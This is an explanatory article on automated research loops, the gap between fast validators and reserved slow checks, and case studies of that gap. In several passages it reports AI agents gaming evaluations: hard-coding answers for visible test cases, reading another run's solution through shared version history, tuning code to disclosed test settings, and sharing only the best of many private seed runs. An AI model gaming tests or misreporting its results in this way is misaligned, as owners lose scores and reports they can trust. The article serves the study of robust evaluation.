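# Checking Fast Validators Against Reserved Slow Tests in Automated Research

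## What fast validators and slow checks are

In automated research, software runs a loop that proposes a candidate, tests it, keeps or discards it, and uses the result to choose the next one. The candidate can be a recipe for training a neural network, a program, a trading rule or a scientific claim. A loop that runs continuously gets through hundreds or thousands of candidates, so its test has to be fast, and a fast test usually measures something easier than what the loop's owner wants. A careful owner therefore reserves a slower, more trustworthy test for a few of the results.

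### Autoresearch, a small research loop

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released a research loop called autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) a small set-up for training another language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch* that three files matter. The file prepare.py contains the data preparation and scoring code, and nobody changes it. The agent may change anything in train.py, which contains the model, optimiser and training procedure. The human writes program.md, which gives the agent its instructions in plain English.

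For each experiment, the agent edits train.py and starts a training run, which stops after five minutes regardless of the edit. The scoring code then computes validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better, and models with different vocabularies can be compared because the unit is a byte of text. If the new score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the previous version. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

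The agent must not be able to edit the scoring code, because it could then lower the score without training a better model. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses autoresearch as a task for its own system and prohibits the agent from changing the time budget, data loader, scoring function, data files or installed packages.

Karpathy's best-known run lasted two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent conducted 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training, and the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Karpathy recorded the result in the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, his project for training a small chat model cheaply. The leaderboard tracks how long a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 evaluations called CORE. The entry for 9 March 2026 applied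 changes that autoresearch had found on a 12-layer model to a 24-layer model, and cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Other people soon repeated the exercise. Red Hat (2026), a software company, ran 198 experiments, kept 29 and improved the validation loss by 2.3%. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly ran 40, of which the agent kept nine and discarded 28, while three crashed, for a gain of 5.9%. SkyPilot, whose software launches computing jobs on rented machines, gave the agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, about 700 of which produced valid results, and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974 for under $300. These results can't be used to rank the runs, because a faster GPU fits more training into five minutes, and Karpathy warns that scores from different machines are not comparable. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities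 of AI agents, lists the nanochat speed-ups under "anecdotes about autonomous contributions", which seems fair for a handful of runs reported by the people who ran them.

### Validators, checks and the gap between them

The five-minute score is autoresearch's **fast validator**, the cheap test that scores every candidate and guides the search. A **slow check** is a costlier test, closer to the real goal, that the owner holds back from the search and applies to few candidates. Autoresearch's slow check is the full GPT-2 run. According to the *nanochat* project page, that run costs about $48, for two hours on eight GPUs at roughly $3 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, a five-minute run on one GPU costs 25 cents, so one slow check costs as much as 192 fast scores.

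A test is a slow check if the search cannot use its results, regardless of how much computation the test needs. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for discovering algorithms, tests candidates in stages and drops the weak ones before the most compute-intensive stage. The results of that stage also go back into the search, so the whole cascade is a fast validator. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes how AIRA2, a system for machine-learning tasks, splits the data for each task into one part for training, one for choosing between candidates, and one that stays hidden from both the agents and the search until the run ends. A score on the hidden part is a slow check, even though it may take only minutes to compute.

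**Promotion** is the loop's decision to keep a candidate as the new best, or to pass it on for use. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) calls the current best the champion, and its loop reverts any change that fails to replace it. Autoresearch promotes a candidate for any improvement. *KARMA* (2026), a loop that edits the knowledge files of an advertising agent, keeps an edit only if the validation score rises by at least 0.01, and otherwise restores a snapshot. An **audit** applies a slow check to a chosen sample of candidates to test whether their fast scores are reliable. *KARMA* does this with a separate hold-out set, which tests whether the edits it kept work on new cases.

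An audit yields a **gap** for each candidate it covers: the fast score minus the slow-check result, both on the same scale. A candidate with a fast score of 80 and a slow-check result of 74 has a gap of 6. (Where lower scores are better, as with bits per byte, one reverses the sign so that a positive gap still means a flattering fast score.) Akhbari defines a similar quantity, the proxy-quality gap, as the absolute difference between the evaluator's score and the true quality of the result, and adds that nobody can compute true quality in practice. The gap in an audit is the measurable stand-in. Writing *F* for the fast score, *S* for the slow-check result and *Q* for true quality,

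*F* − *S* = (*F* − *Q*) − (*S* − *Q*).

The measured gap is the fast validator's error minus the slow check's error. If both tests make the same error, the gap is zero even though both are wrong. This is a **shared blind spot**, and repeating the audit with the same slow check will not reveal it.

**Drift** is the growth of the average gap, or the loss of agreement in ranking, as the search goes on. The two forms cause different problems, and SkyPilot's run contains something like each of them. Thirteen of its GPUs were H100s and three were faster H200s, and identical configurations scored about 0.005 better on the H200s. An offset like this doesn't change the ranking of candidates if they all run on the same hardware, but it can look like progress if they don't. SkyPilot labels the agent's score of 0.975, reached after about 560 experiments, as an H200 result. If the previous best of 0.977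 came from an H100, the faster chip alone could explain the improvement.

After noticing the offset, the agent began screening ideas on the H100s and rerunning the best two or three on the H200s, where some rankings changed. One setting for the final learning rate sometimes won on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s, probably because a longer run gains more from a higher rate near its end. A ranking error is worse for a loop than a constant offset because it causes the loop to promote the wrong candidate. However, the H200 reruns were a weak slow check because they used the same validation text as the H100 runs, so a candidate that suited that text by luck would have passed both.

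### Why the slow check cannot replace the fast one

The most obvious reason to use a fast validator is cost. Putting all 700 of Karpathy's experiments through the full GPT-2 run, at $48 each, would have cost about $33,600, compared with about $175 for 700 five-minute runs at the same hourly rate.

Delay does more harm than the cost of the runs suggests, because each result in a loop shapes the next proposal. Seven hundred two-hour runs take 58 days if they are done one after another. Extra machines shorten the wait only when the experiments do not depend on each other. Some delays cannot be shortened by spending more money. If a trading rule needs three months of live trading before anyone can judge it, researchers can make only four successive decisions a year.

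Slow checks are also limited in supply. A field has only so many qualified reviewers, and a sealed test set stays sealed only while its results do not guide the search, so each use makes it a little less reliable. Finally, real use can have irreversible effects. A bad trading rule loses money and a bad medical protocol harms patients, so a loop that tries a thousand candidates and rejects most of them cannot use real deployment to screen them.

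### Why a loop needs one anyway

A short test can mislead even when its code has no fault. One example is batch size, the amount of text a model processes between two adjustments of its weights. O'Reilly's writer and SkyPilot both report that their agents halved it early and saw gains, which both attribute to smaller batches allowing more adjustments within five minutes. A month earlier, Karpathy had increased it on the full nanochat run. He found that the old batch size suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with twice as much. Both findings are correct, but the five-minute score measures only five-minute training of small models, so an owner who wants a larger model has to find out separately which results carry over.

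A fast score can also accurately measure the wrong thing. O'Reilly's writer noticed that experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping and went through the logs. A linter, a tool that tidies code automatically, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file. From then on, the machine trained a different configuration from the one the agent recorded. The runs finished with plausible scores, and about four hours of computing were wasted before a human looked. Rerunning the recorded file on a clean machine would probably have exposed the mismatch.

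A loop that picks the best of many noisy scores also tends to pick scores that are too high by chance, and the effect grows as it tries more candidates. In *Auto-research*, the newsletter writer adlrocha notes that some gains from one autoresearch session failed to appear in the next, and quotes Karpathy's comment that "these things are fragile."

### Four families of slow check

Slow checks fall into four families according to where their extra information comes from. The costs and delays in the table are rough estimates and vary widely between fields.

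| Family | Typical cost per check | Typical delay | What it adds to the fast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed data | Computing for one evaluation: cents to hundreds of dollars, plus the cost of collecting the data | Minutes to hours | Whether the result holds on examples the search never used |
| Passage of time | Little beyond monitoring, unless money is at stake meanwhile | Weeks to a year | Whether the result holds on data that did not exist during the search |
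| Expert judgement | Hours of a specialist's time: hundreds to thousands of dollars | Days to weeks | Faults of method, logic or purpose that no score records |
| Real use | Engineering, monitoring and the harm from failures: thousands of dollars upwards | Days to months | The effect on actual users, markets or machines |

The GPT-2 run is closest to the first row, though its evaluations are public and so not strictly sealed. Nanochat's rules for new records also include some checks of the kind in the third row. Karpathy considers whether a faster recipe bloats the code or seems too esoteric, and whether it will carry over to models of other depths, and weighs the answers against the gain in speed.

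Before his overnight run, O'Reilly's writer had used a similar pattern on 15 sets of instructions that he kept for a coding agent, assigning one agent to find and fix the faults in each. The agents reported that they had improved 13 of the sets, but his review found that three of those 13 had become worse in some way. One agent had removed a step that asks the user a question, because nobody had documented why it was there. Another had made a description so precise that it no longer matched the vague and misspelled requests that people type. Catching the first fault takes someone who remembers the purpose of the step. Real use would eventually have exposed the second, but only after it had caused problems for users.

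### Errors in the slow check

A slow check is closer to the truth than the fast score, but it still has errors. Karpathy trained the early March nanochat record seven times with the same command. The CORE results ranged from 0.25119 to 0.26765, and three of the seven fell below the GPT-2 threshold of 0.256525. He accepted the record because the mean, 0.25714, was above the threshold. But the runs had a standard deviation of about 0.005, which gives the mean of seven an uncertainty of about 0.002, three times its margin over the threshold. Without the best run, the mean would have been 0.2554, below the threshold. A single run would have passed or failed more or less by chance.

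The evidence for the autoresearch record is stronger. Its five runs averaged 0.2690, which is above the threshold by more than five times the uncertainty if they varied as much as the earlier seven. The five runs tested all the changes together, so one or two useless or harmful changes could still be among the good ones.

Karpathy notes that bits per byte is a smoother measure than CORE as long as the training data stay the same. Bits per byte, the fast score, is therefore more precise, but CORE, the slow check, is more relevant, and disagreements between them can be hard to settle. Between the second and third nanochat records, bits per byte got slightly worse, from 0.7450 to 0.7465, while CORE improved from 0.2578 to 0.2602. That improvement is well within the variation between identical runs. Repeating the slow check would settle the question, but each repeat would cost roughly $66 to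 $70 because these earlier runs took nearly three hours each.

### A worked example

A hypothetical team, described here in round numbers, runs a research loop that scores 1,000 candidates a week at $2 each and promotes 20 of them. A slow check costs $2,000. This price ratio of 1,000 to 1 is steeper than nanochat's 192 to 1 for a single run, but close to what Karpathy accepted in practice, since five repeats of the 1.80-hour run cost about $216, as much as some 860 five-minute scores. The 2% promotion rate is a little below the rate in his two-day run, which produced 20 changes from 700 experiments.

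The team spends $2,000 a week on fast scores, the same as the price of one slow check. Checking every candidate would cost $2 million a week, and checking only the promotions would cost $40,000. Suppose the team pays for one slow check a week, on a promoted candidate, which doubles its spending to $4,000. Its **audit rate**, the share of candidates that receive a slow check, is then 5% of promotions and 0.1% of all candidates. Its **trial count** is the number of candidates the search has scored, including those it discarded. After ten weeks the trial count reaches 10,000, and the team has promoted 200 candidates and checked ten. Whether ten checks are enough depends on how large a gap the team needs to notice and how noisy the slow check is. The right amount to spend on checks each week depends on what a bad promotion costs.

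## Why the fast score drifts away from real quality

The gap between the fast score and real quality can grow for four reasons. The search may pick candidates that scored well by luck, which is selection on noise. The fast score may omit part of the goal. Conditions may change, so that a score that was reliable for early candidates becomes unreliable for later ones. Or the search may find and exploit a flaw in the test. The cause matters because each needs a different fix. For example, repeating a noisy test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the test omits part of the goal.

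All four are forms of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. Regressional effects come from selection on noise, and extremal effects come from changes in conditions. Causal and adversarial effects cover most omissions and exploits, though many real cases fit more than one category.

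### Selection on noise

Suppose the true quality *Q* of the candidates is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, and the fast validator adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The fast score *F* = *Q* + error then has standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). Let *m*(*N*) be the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest fast score among *N* candidates will on average be *m*(*N*) × √(σ² + τ²) above the mean.

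Part of that lead is luck. The error contributes σ² of the total variance of σ² + τ², and with normal distributions it contributes the same fraction, on average, of any candidate's lead over the mean. Multiplying the lead by that fraction gives the amount by which the fast score overstates the winner:

expected *F* − *Q* of the winner = *m*(*N*) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With σ = τ = 1 point and *N* = 1,000, *m*(*N*) is about 3.24. The winner scores 4.6 points above the mean, half of it real and half luck. With ten times as many candidates, the luck rises only from 2.3 to 2.7 points, because *m*(*N*) grows very slowly. Halving the noise has a much larger effect, cutting the luck for 1,000 candidates to 0.7 points.

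The formula also gives a baseline for audits. The hypothetical team that scores 1,000 candidates a week and promotes the best 20 should expect those 20 to have an average gap of about 1.7 points (again with σ = τ = 1), even if noise is the fast validator's only fault. The team should therefore be alarmed by a rise from 1.7 to 3, but not by the 1.7 itself.

If noise is the only problem, further search still helps on average. The candidate with the highest fast score has the highest expected quality, and the top scorer among 10,000 candidates is better, on average, than the top scorer among 1,000. But the real share of the gains can become very small. As a loop matures, its candidates tend to be minor variations on the champion, so τ shrinks while σ stays the same. With τ = 0.25, the top scorer among 1,000 leads the mean by 3.3 points on the fast score, but only 0.2 points of that lead are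 real.

If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's whole lead is luck. Given the noise in nanochat's CORE results, the top scorer among 20 equally good recipes, each run once, would score about 0.009 above the average. That is nearly four times the improvement between the second and third nanochat records.

Akhbari calls this selection effect the overfitting tax and points out that *N* counts every trial, so spreading the search over more generations doesn't avoid it. Leaving attempts out of the record doesn't avoid it either. Akhbari describes agents in one system, the Automated Alignment Researcher, that privately ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result. But candidates in a loop descend from each other and often share the same errors, so the effective *N* may be well below the trial count.

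*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes selection on noise as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction multiplies each candidate's lead over the mean by τ²/(σ² + τ²), which is one half in the example above. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio, explained in the section on walk-forward tests, makes a related correction for trading rules. The hard part is estimating σ. Rerunning a few candidates with new random seeds captures only part of σ if the validation text stays the same, as it did in SkyPilot's reruns.

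### Rare, large errors

Much of the reassurance above depends on normal distributions, which make very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens without that assumption. It models the score as true value plus an independent error, selects everything above a threshold, and lets the threshold rise without limit.

The effect of selecting more strictly on the fast score depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If their probability shrinks faster than any exponential curve and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average falls back to that of a candidate picked at random, because nearly all extreme scores then come from extreme error rather than extreme true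 value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than that of true value, higher scores among the top candidates go with lower true value.

In a hypothetical example with realistic numbers, σ and τ are still 1, but one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring code that adds 10 points.

| Candidates scored | Real lead of the winner, normal noise only | Real lead of the winner, with the rare fault |
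|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.07 |

With the fault, the winner's expected quality peaks at around 150 candidates. A search through 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one candidate that triggers the fault, and such a candidate then wins regardless of its quality. The slight recovery at 10,000 comes from competition among the ten or so candidates that trigger the fault. The fast score rises throughout, so it doesn't reflect these changes in quality.

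Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two reward models, which score a language model's output during training. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too. They add that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, although the more reassuring theorem requires independence. A research loop usually scores candidates by running code, and a bug in code can add almost any amount to a score, so there is little reason to assume that its errors are also light-tailed.

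A system can exploit errors in the fast score even while staying close to a trusted starting point. Developers often penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour during training. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can still reach an arbitrarily high average score under such a penalty, by producing an output with an enormous score so rarely that the penalty hardly changes. A loop that permits only small edits to a trusted program probably has a similar weakness, because one changed line can trigger a scoring fault.

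### Omissions, changed conditions and exploited flaws

Leaving something out of the fast score does little harm unless raising the score makes that thing worse. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height. If height and skill are unrelated, the team gets tall players of ordinary skill. But if a score measures only speed, a training script can gain a little from each of 50 special cases and become too tangled to maintain.

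A fast score can also mislead when it measures something that often accompanies quality instead of quality itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score long answers highly, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

A score that was accurate under every tested condition can fail when conditions change. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Its readings match the damage well on ordinary days but fail in extreme wind, when accuracy matters most. A search for extreme scores tends to lead to conditions where the score fails, and a good match between score and real quality in early candidates gives no warning of this. Sometimes the candidate itself changes the conditions. In Manheim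 and Garrabrant's example, a wind farm's turbines slow the wind below the speeds originally measured.

Exploiting a flaw means raising the score without doing the work, as when a teacher changes students' grades instead of teaching. The agent can do this without intending to, because a loop that tries enough edits and keeps whatever scores best will keep one that breaks the scoring code in a way that raises the score.

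The four causes leave different traces:

| Cause | What happens to the fast score | What happens to the slow check | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise | The winner's score drops on a rerun | It still rises, but by less | Score the winner again with new seeds and new data of the same kind |
| Omitted part of the goal | It holds up on reruns | It flattens or falls as the omitted part suffers | Compare candidates that differ mainly in the suspected trait |
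| Changed conditions | It holds up on reruns under the old conditions | It agrees up to some score or date, then breaks away | Plot the gap against the fast score and against time |
| Exploited flaw | It jumps, sometimes to an impossible value | It collapses for the candidates that use the flaw | Read the candidate, repair the test and score again |

### The Little Scientist

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a case that shows several of these traces together. Travis Smith, an independent researcher, built a loop in which a language model writes programs that find DNA motifs, the short patterns where particular proteins attach to the genome. Each program's score is its AUROC, the probability that the motif it finds ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1.

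In the original loop, the model stated a hypothesis, predicted its score and explained the result. The loop produced a program that beat STREME, a standard tool, by 0.842 to 0.803 on data for 132 proteins. To find out which parts of the loop had mattered, Smith ran ten versions of it ten times each, with 15 scored attempts per run. For comparison, he collected 202 one-shot programs, each written by a fresh agent that received no feedback on its score.

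The fast validator in this experiment covered 15 proteins and used data that Smith describes as synthetic. He later ran a slow check on 256 saved programs from the loops and 197 of the one-shot programs. The slow check used 53 proteins, with decoys taken from random regions of the human genome.

For most of the one-shot programs, the two scores rose together. This stopped at a fast score of about 0.87, roughly the highest that any one-shot program reached. The loops reached higher fast scores, but their slow-check results were poor there. In one run, the slow-check result rose from 0.816 to 0.844 by the middle of the run and then fell to 0.699, while the fast score climbed to 1.019. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the fast score must have included something else, probably the speed bonus that Smith's diagnostic reports list. In a related set of runs with other search software, the final champions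 had fast scores of about 1.0 but slow-check results of only 0.58 to 0.60. Some of them returned no pattern on real data.

Smith found the same failure among the one-shot programs, which had not gone through repeated feedback and revision. He drew random groups of different sizes from the two one-shot pools, picked the program with the highest fast score in each group, and looked up its slow-check result. In one pool, the result got worse as the groups grew, so choosing the top fast score from a larger group was enough to cause the failure, as in the invented example of the scoring fault.

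However, that decline comes from a single bad program, which had the highest fast score of the 114 in its pool. The larger the group, the more likely it was to contain that program. The other pool had no such program, and its curve levelled off without falling. Smith's result shows that selection can cause the failure without iteration, but one bad program in two pools is little evidence of how often it will.

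The comparison between loops shows the loss of ranking more clearly. The simplest version, which gave the model only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its last attempt, had an average best fast score of 0.891. The full version, with hypotheses and predictions, had 0.803, the lowest of the ten. The simplest version's lead of 0.09 disappeared on the slow check, where the best program from the full version scored 0.877, against 0.874 for the simplest version and 0.876 for the best one-shot program. These three figures are each the highest of many slow-check results, so they also reflect some luck. The best one-shot program had a fast score of only 0.802, so a rule that promoted the highest fast score would have excluded it.

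An earlier stage of the project had stalled for 49 runs on a different synthetic test, which Smith concluded was too weakly related to real performance to guide the search. He replaced it with data from real experiments, and the next full search reached 0.846 in ten days. He also repaired the feedback, rewrote the instructions and moved the scoring out of the agent's reach, so the result can't be attributed to the new data alone.

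Drift this severe is not inevitable, and the section on leakage describes research agents that mostly avoided overfitting.

### A-Evolve-Training

Smith could afford hundreds of attempts because each one was cheap. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe a loop at the other end of the cost range. Their system, built at Amazon, improves a language model with 30 billion parameters by changing its post-training, the further training that follows the initial training on general text. They contrast its costs with those of loops that work on models of about 124 million parameters, such as autoresearch:

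| Element | Small model, about 124 million parameters | A-Evolve-Training, 30 billion parameters | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses to choose from | Mostly architecture and optimiser settings | Also data construction, training method, data mixture and evaluation design | 10 |
| Running one experiment | Minutes, on a short script | Multi-week runs on H200 GPUs | 1,000 |
| Dividing up the budget | Feedback within minutes, so broad sweeps and retries are affordable | Feedback after hours or days, so only a few ideas get a trial | 100 |
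| Infrastructure | One GPU, one script and one metric | A GPU cluster with storage, evaluation and failure recovery | 100 |

The ratios, which Shi and colleagues present as illustrations, are imprecise. A thousand times five minutes is about three and a half days, which is closer to the feedback times in the table than to multi-week runs. Even so, a small loop can average out noise by repeating an experiment, while at 30 billion parameters each repeat requires another full training run.

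The team entered its system in NVIDIA's Nemotron reasoning challenge, a public competition in which everyone trains the same model to solve logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same unmodified training set-up. One reran the baseline to measure noise, and the other seven tried different changes. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search policy for the next round. The fast score was an internal development score, and the external score came from the public leaderboard.

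| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

For the first two rounds, the internal score was an excellent guide to the leaderboard score. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness. The score on these puzzles had long been no higher than about 0.65, and the agents raised it to as much as 0.82. Several candidates reached overall internal scores of 0.93 or 0.94, but their leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

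Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, because it opened suddenly and across several candidates. A further experiment is also evidence against noise. When the loop gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse. The loop had apparently been improving something that the leaderboard hardly measured, either because the leaderboard has fewer equation puzzles or because its equation puzzles are different. Shi and colleagues report only total leaderboard scores, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

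The loop then switched from searching for higher internal scores to searching for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the external one. The agents rebalanced the types of puzzle in the training data and used a reweighted score to choose which saved version of the model to keep. In round 4, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86, one point below the best human entry.

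Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery by the loop. The evidence that the internal score had stopped working is strong, since that score rose by 0.09 in a round when the leaderboard score rose by 0.01. The evidence that the new policy worked better is much weaker. The leaderboard score rose by another 0.01 under the new policy, but it had risen just as much in the previous round under the old one. This was also a single campaign that nobody has repeated. The loop also had help noticing the problem, because it had fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores.

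Following those instructions meant reading the leaderboard after every round and using it to decide what to try next. By round 4 the leaderboard had therefore become a second, slower validator instead of a sealed test. The search can't have learned much from it with only a few dozen candidates, but even a little is enough to produce differences of 0.01.

A-Evolve-Training ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, while the competition was still using public scores. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, final scoring used a private leaderboard, with the teams "re" and "vli" finishing first and second. A-Evolve-Training's final private rank does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much lower, if at all, its 0.86 score would be on puzzles not used in the search.

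## Sealed test sets

A sealed test set is a slow check made of examples or conditions that the search never uses, like the private leaderboard in NVIDIA's competition. It usually takes fewer resources than other slow checks, because scoring a candidate on hidden examples takes about as many as scoring it on visible ones. But a sealed set can expose a flaw only if it differs from the fast validator in a way that makes the flaw affect the score, so the owner has to choose that difference with particular flaws in mind.

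### Building and keeping the set

Sealed data are safest when the agent's machine has never held them. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapts autoresearch to look for better economic forecasts. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gave the agent data up to 2016, collected the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the search had ended, and scored each final program on them once. The agent could not have found these data in its workspace, but the language model behind it may have read about those years during training, so Shin treats the results as a guardrail and not as proof.

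An owner who wants to score many candidates automatically has to keep the sealed data closer to the research loop. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. The sealed data belonged to a separate user account, and only the scoring program could read it. The agents worked under another account, submitted a trained model and received aggregate scores.

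This kind of separation is necessary because agents explore the files they can reach. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex on a task described below. One early Codex run had its own folder but shared a version history with the other runs, and it used that history to read another agent's unfinished solution. An early Claude Code run started in a folder where the test file was visible. The researchers discarded both runs and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project, with no history and no test data. Claude Code also twice saved advice for "future runs" in its own long-term memory. No later run received that advice, but only because none reused an old folder path.

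The owner also has to decide what to tell the agent about the sealed set. Askarbekuly and colleagues told both agents that a sealed set existed and that memorised answers would not help on it. Chen and colleagues write in their main text that the agents' briefing never mentioned the held-out benchmark, but an appendix lists a note in the briefing that one exists. Telling the agent that a sealed set exists probably does little harm and may discourage memorising.

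Knowing what the set contains is much worse. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had language models speed up programs for graphics processors, and three of the task descriptions mistakenly named the setting reserved for the final, sealed test. In one, that setting was SHAKE128, a hash function, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a special section of code for it, which the sealed test then measured. Four winning programs contained code of this kind. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, all four cases disappeared. In one case, the winner ran at 2.31 times the original program's speed on the sealed setting with the disclosure, and at 0.68 times without it.

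Gallego and Shin each opened the sealed set only once, after the search, to test the final candidate, so its results could not guide the search. The owner should also score the starting program in the same session. *Metal-Sci* (2026), Gallego's earlier paper on some of the same tasks, found that measured speeds on a sealed setting could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, partly because of the chip's temperature.

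### Choosing what differs

A sealed set that closely resembles the fast validator will approve candidates that work only under those conditions. If it differs in many ways at once, more candidates will fail, but the owner won't know which difference was responsible. The main options are:

| What differs | Example | What it can expose | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Other recordings from the same app | Memorised answers and lucky fits | Dependence on that app's users or equipment |
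| Settings | A different problem size | Code tuned to the tested sizes | Faults at sizes that neither test uses |
| Period | Later years of the same data | Patterns that held only in the past | Faults that appear only in conditions still to come |
| Dataset | Another team's test of the same behaviour | Tricks that suit one test's wording or scoring | Errors that both teams made |
| Task format | An agent using tools instead of answering one prompt | Fixes that work only in one format | Faults that need a longer or harder task |
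| Scale | A larger model | Methods that work only on small models | Faults that appear at still larger scales |

### Memorised verses

Askarbekuly and colleagues used recordings from a bot that helps people memorise the Quran. Speech-recognition software had transcribed 258 recordings, with errors. The agent had to write a program that identifies which verses the person recited and where each begins, or reports that the recording contains no recitation. The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better. An empty program that always reports no recitation scores 2.

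The first experiment had no sealed set, and whenever a program got a recording wrong, the score report printed the right verse numbers. Over three runs each, Codex averaged a score of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. All six programs used much the same algorithm, and after 13 experiments, when the last Claude Code runs stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead. Codex then wrote special cases for the recordings its programs still got wrong. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One of the Codex programs recognised a particular garbled transcript and returned the answer for it.

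For the second experiment, the researchers gave the agents 151 recordings and sealed the other 107. They also removed the right answers from the score report, told the agents about the sealed set and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's new programs contained no memorised verse numbers. The researchers made all four changes at once, so nobody can say how much the sealed set contributed.

They had expected Codex's programs to do badly on the sealed recordings. But Codex did better on the two error rates that concern actual recitation, averaging 0.085 against Claude Code's 0.121. Two of its runs had fast scores of about 0.008 and sealed scores about ten times higher, yet they produced some of the best programs in the experiment. A large gap between the two scores means the fast score is unreliable, but the candidate may still be good.

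On the full score, Codex's average gap was much larger than Claude Code's (0.231 against 0.052), but nearly all of that difference comes from a single recording. Only two of the 107 sealed recordings contained no recitation, so a mistake on either one adds 0.5 to the score, and one Codex program made such a mistake. Without it, Codex's average gap would have been about 0.065. The same problem affects the comparison with the hand-built program that the agents' work replaced. That program's score on the sealed recordings was 0.760, about ten times the best agent-built program's 0.079, but 0.5 of it also came from one recording without recitation. On the other two error rates, the improvement is about threefold. An owner who cares about a rare case needs to put many examples of it in the sealed set, even if that makes the set less typical of everyday use.

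The researchers split the data by recording rather than by person, so the same reciter could appear in both parts. All the text also came from the same speech-recognition service. A program that relied on the traits of particular reciters or of that service would have passed the sealed test.

### GPU programs tuned to the test

Gallego's study changed the settings instead of the samples. It covers 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, each with a working program that runs on an Apple computer's graphics processor. A language model proposed one revision at a time. The loop kept a revision if it ran faster on a few visible settings and gave correct results on all of them. Nobody asked the models to exploit the test, and the instructions required code that would work for any setting.

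In 53 searches, the winner was at least 5% faster than the original program on the visible settings. In 16 of the 53, or 30%, the winner failed to achieve this on the sealed setting. Gallego read the code and sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to the visible settings and slow elsewhere | 9 | A Fourier transform ran 2.95 times as fast on visible sizes and 0.23 times as fast on the sealed size |
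| Code that gives wrong results elsewhere | 2 | A sampling program handled 8, 16 and 32 dimensions but failed at 24 |
| A strategy that suits the visible data | 3 | A cryptographic sum ran 6.87 times as fast on evenly spread values and 1.02 times as fast on unevenly spread ones |
| No room for improvement at the sealed setting | 2 | A wave simulation already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit |

One case from the largest group shows how the tuning arises. A cryptographic task had a parameter *d*, which was 2 in every visible setting. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast code path for *d* = 2 and left a general one for all other values. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the visible settings, but 10% slower than the original on the sealed setting, where *d* was 3.

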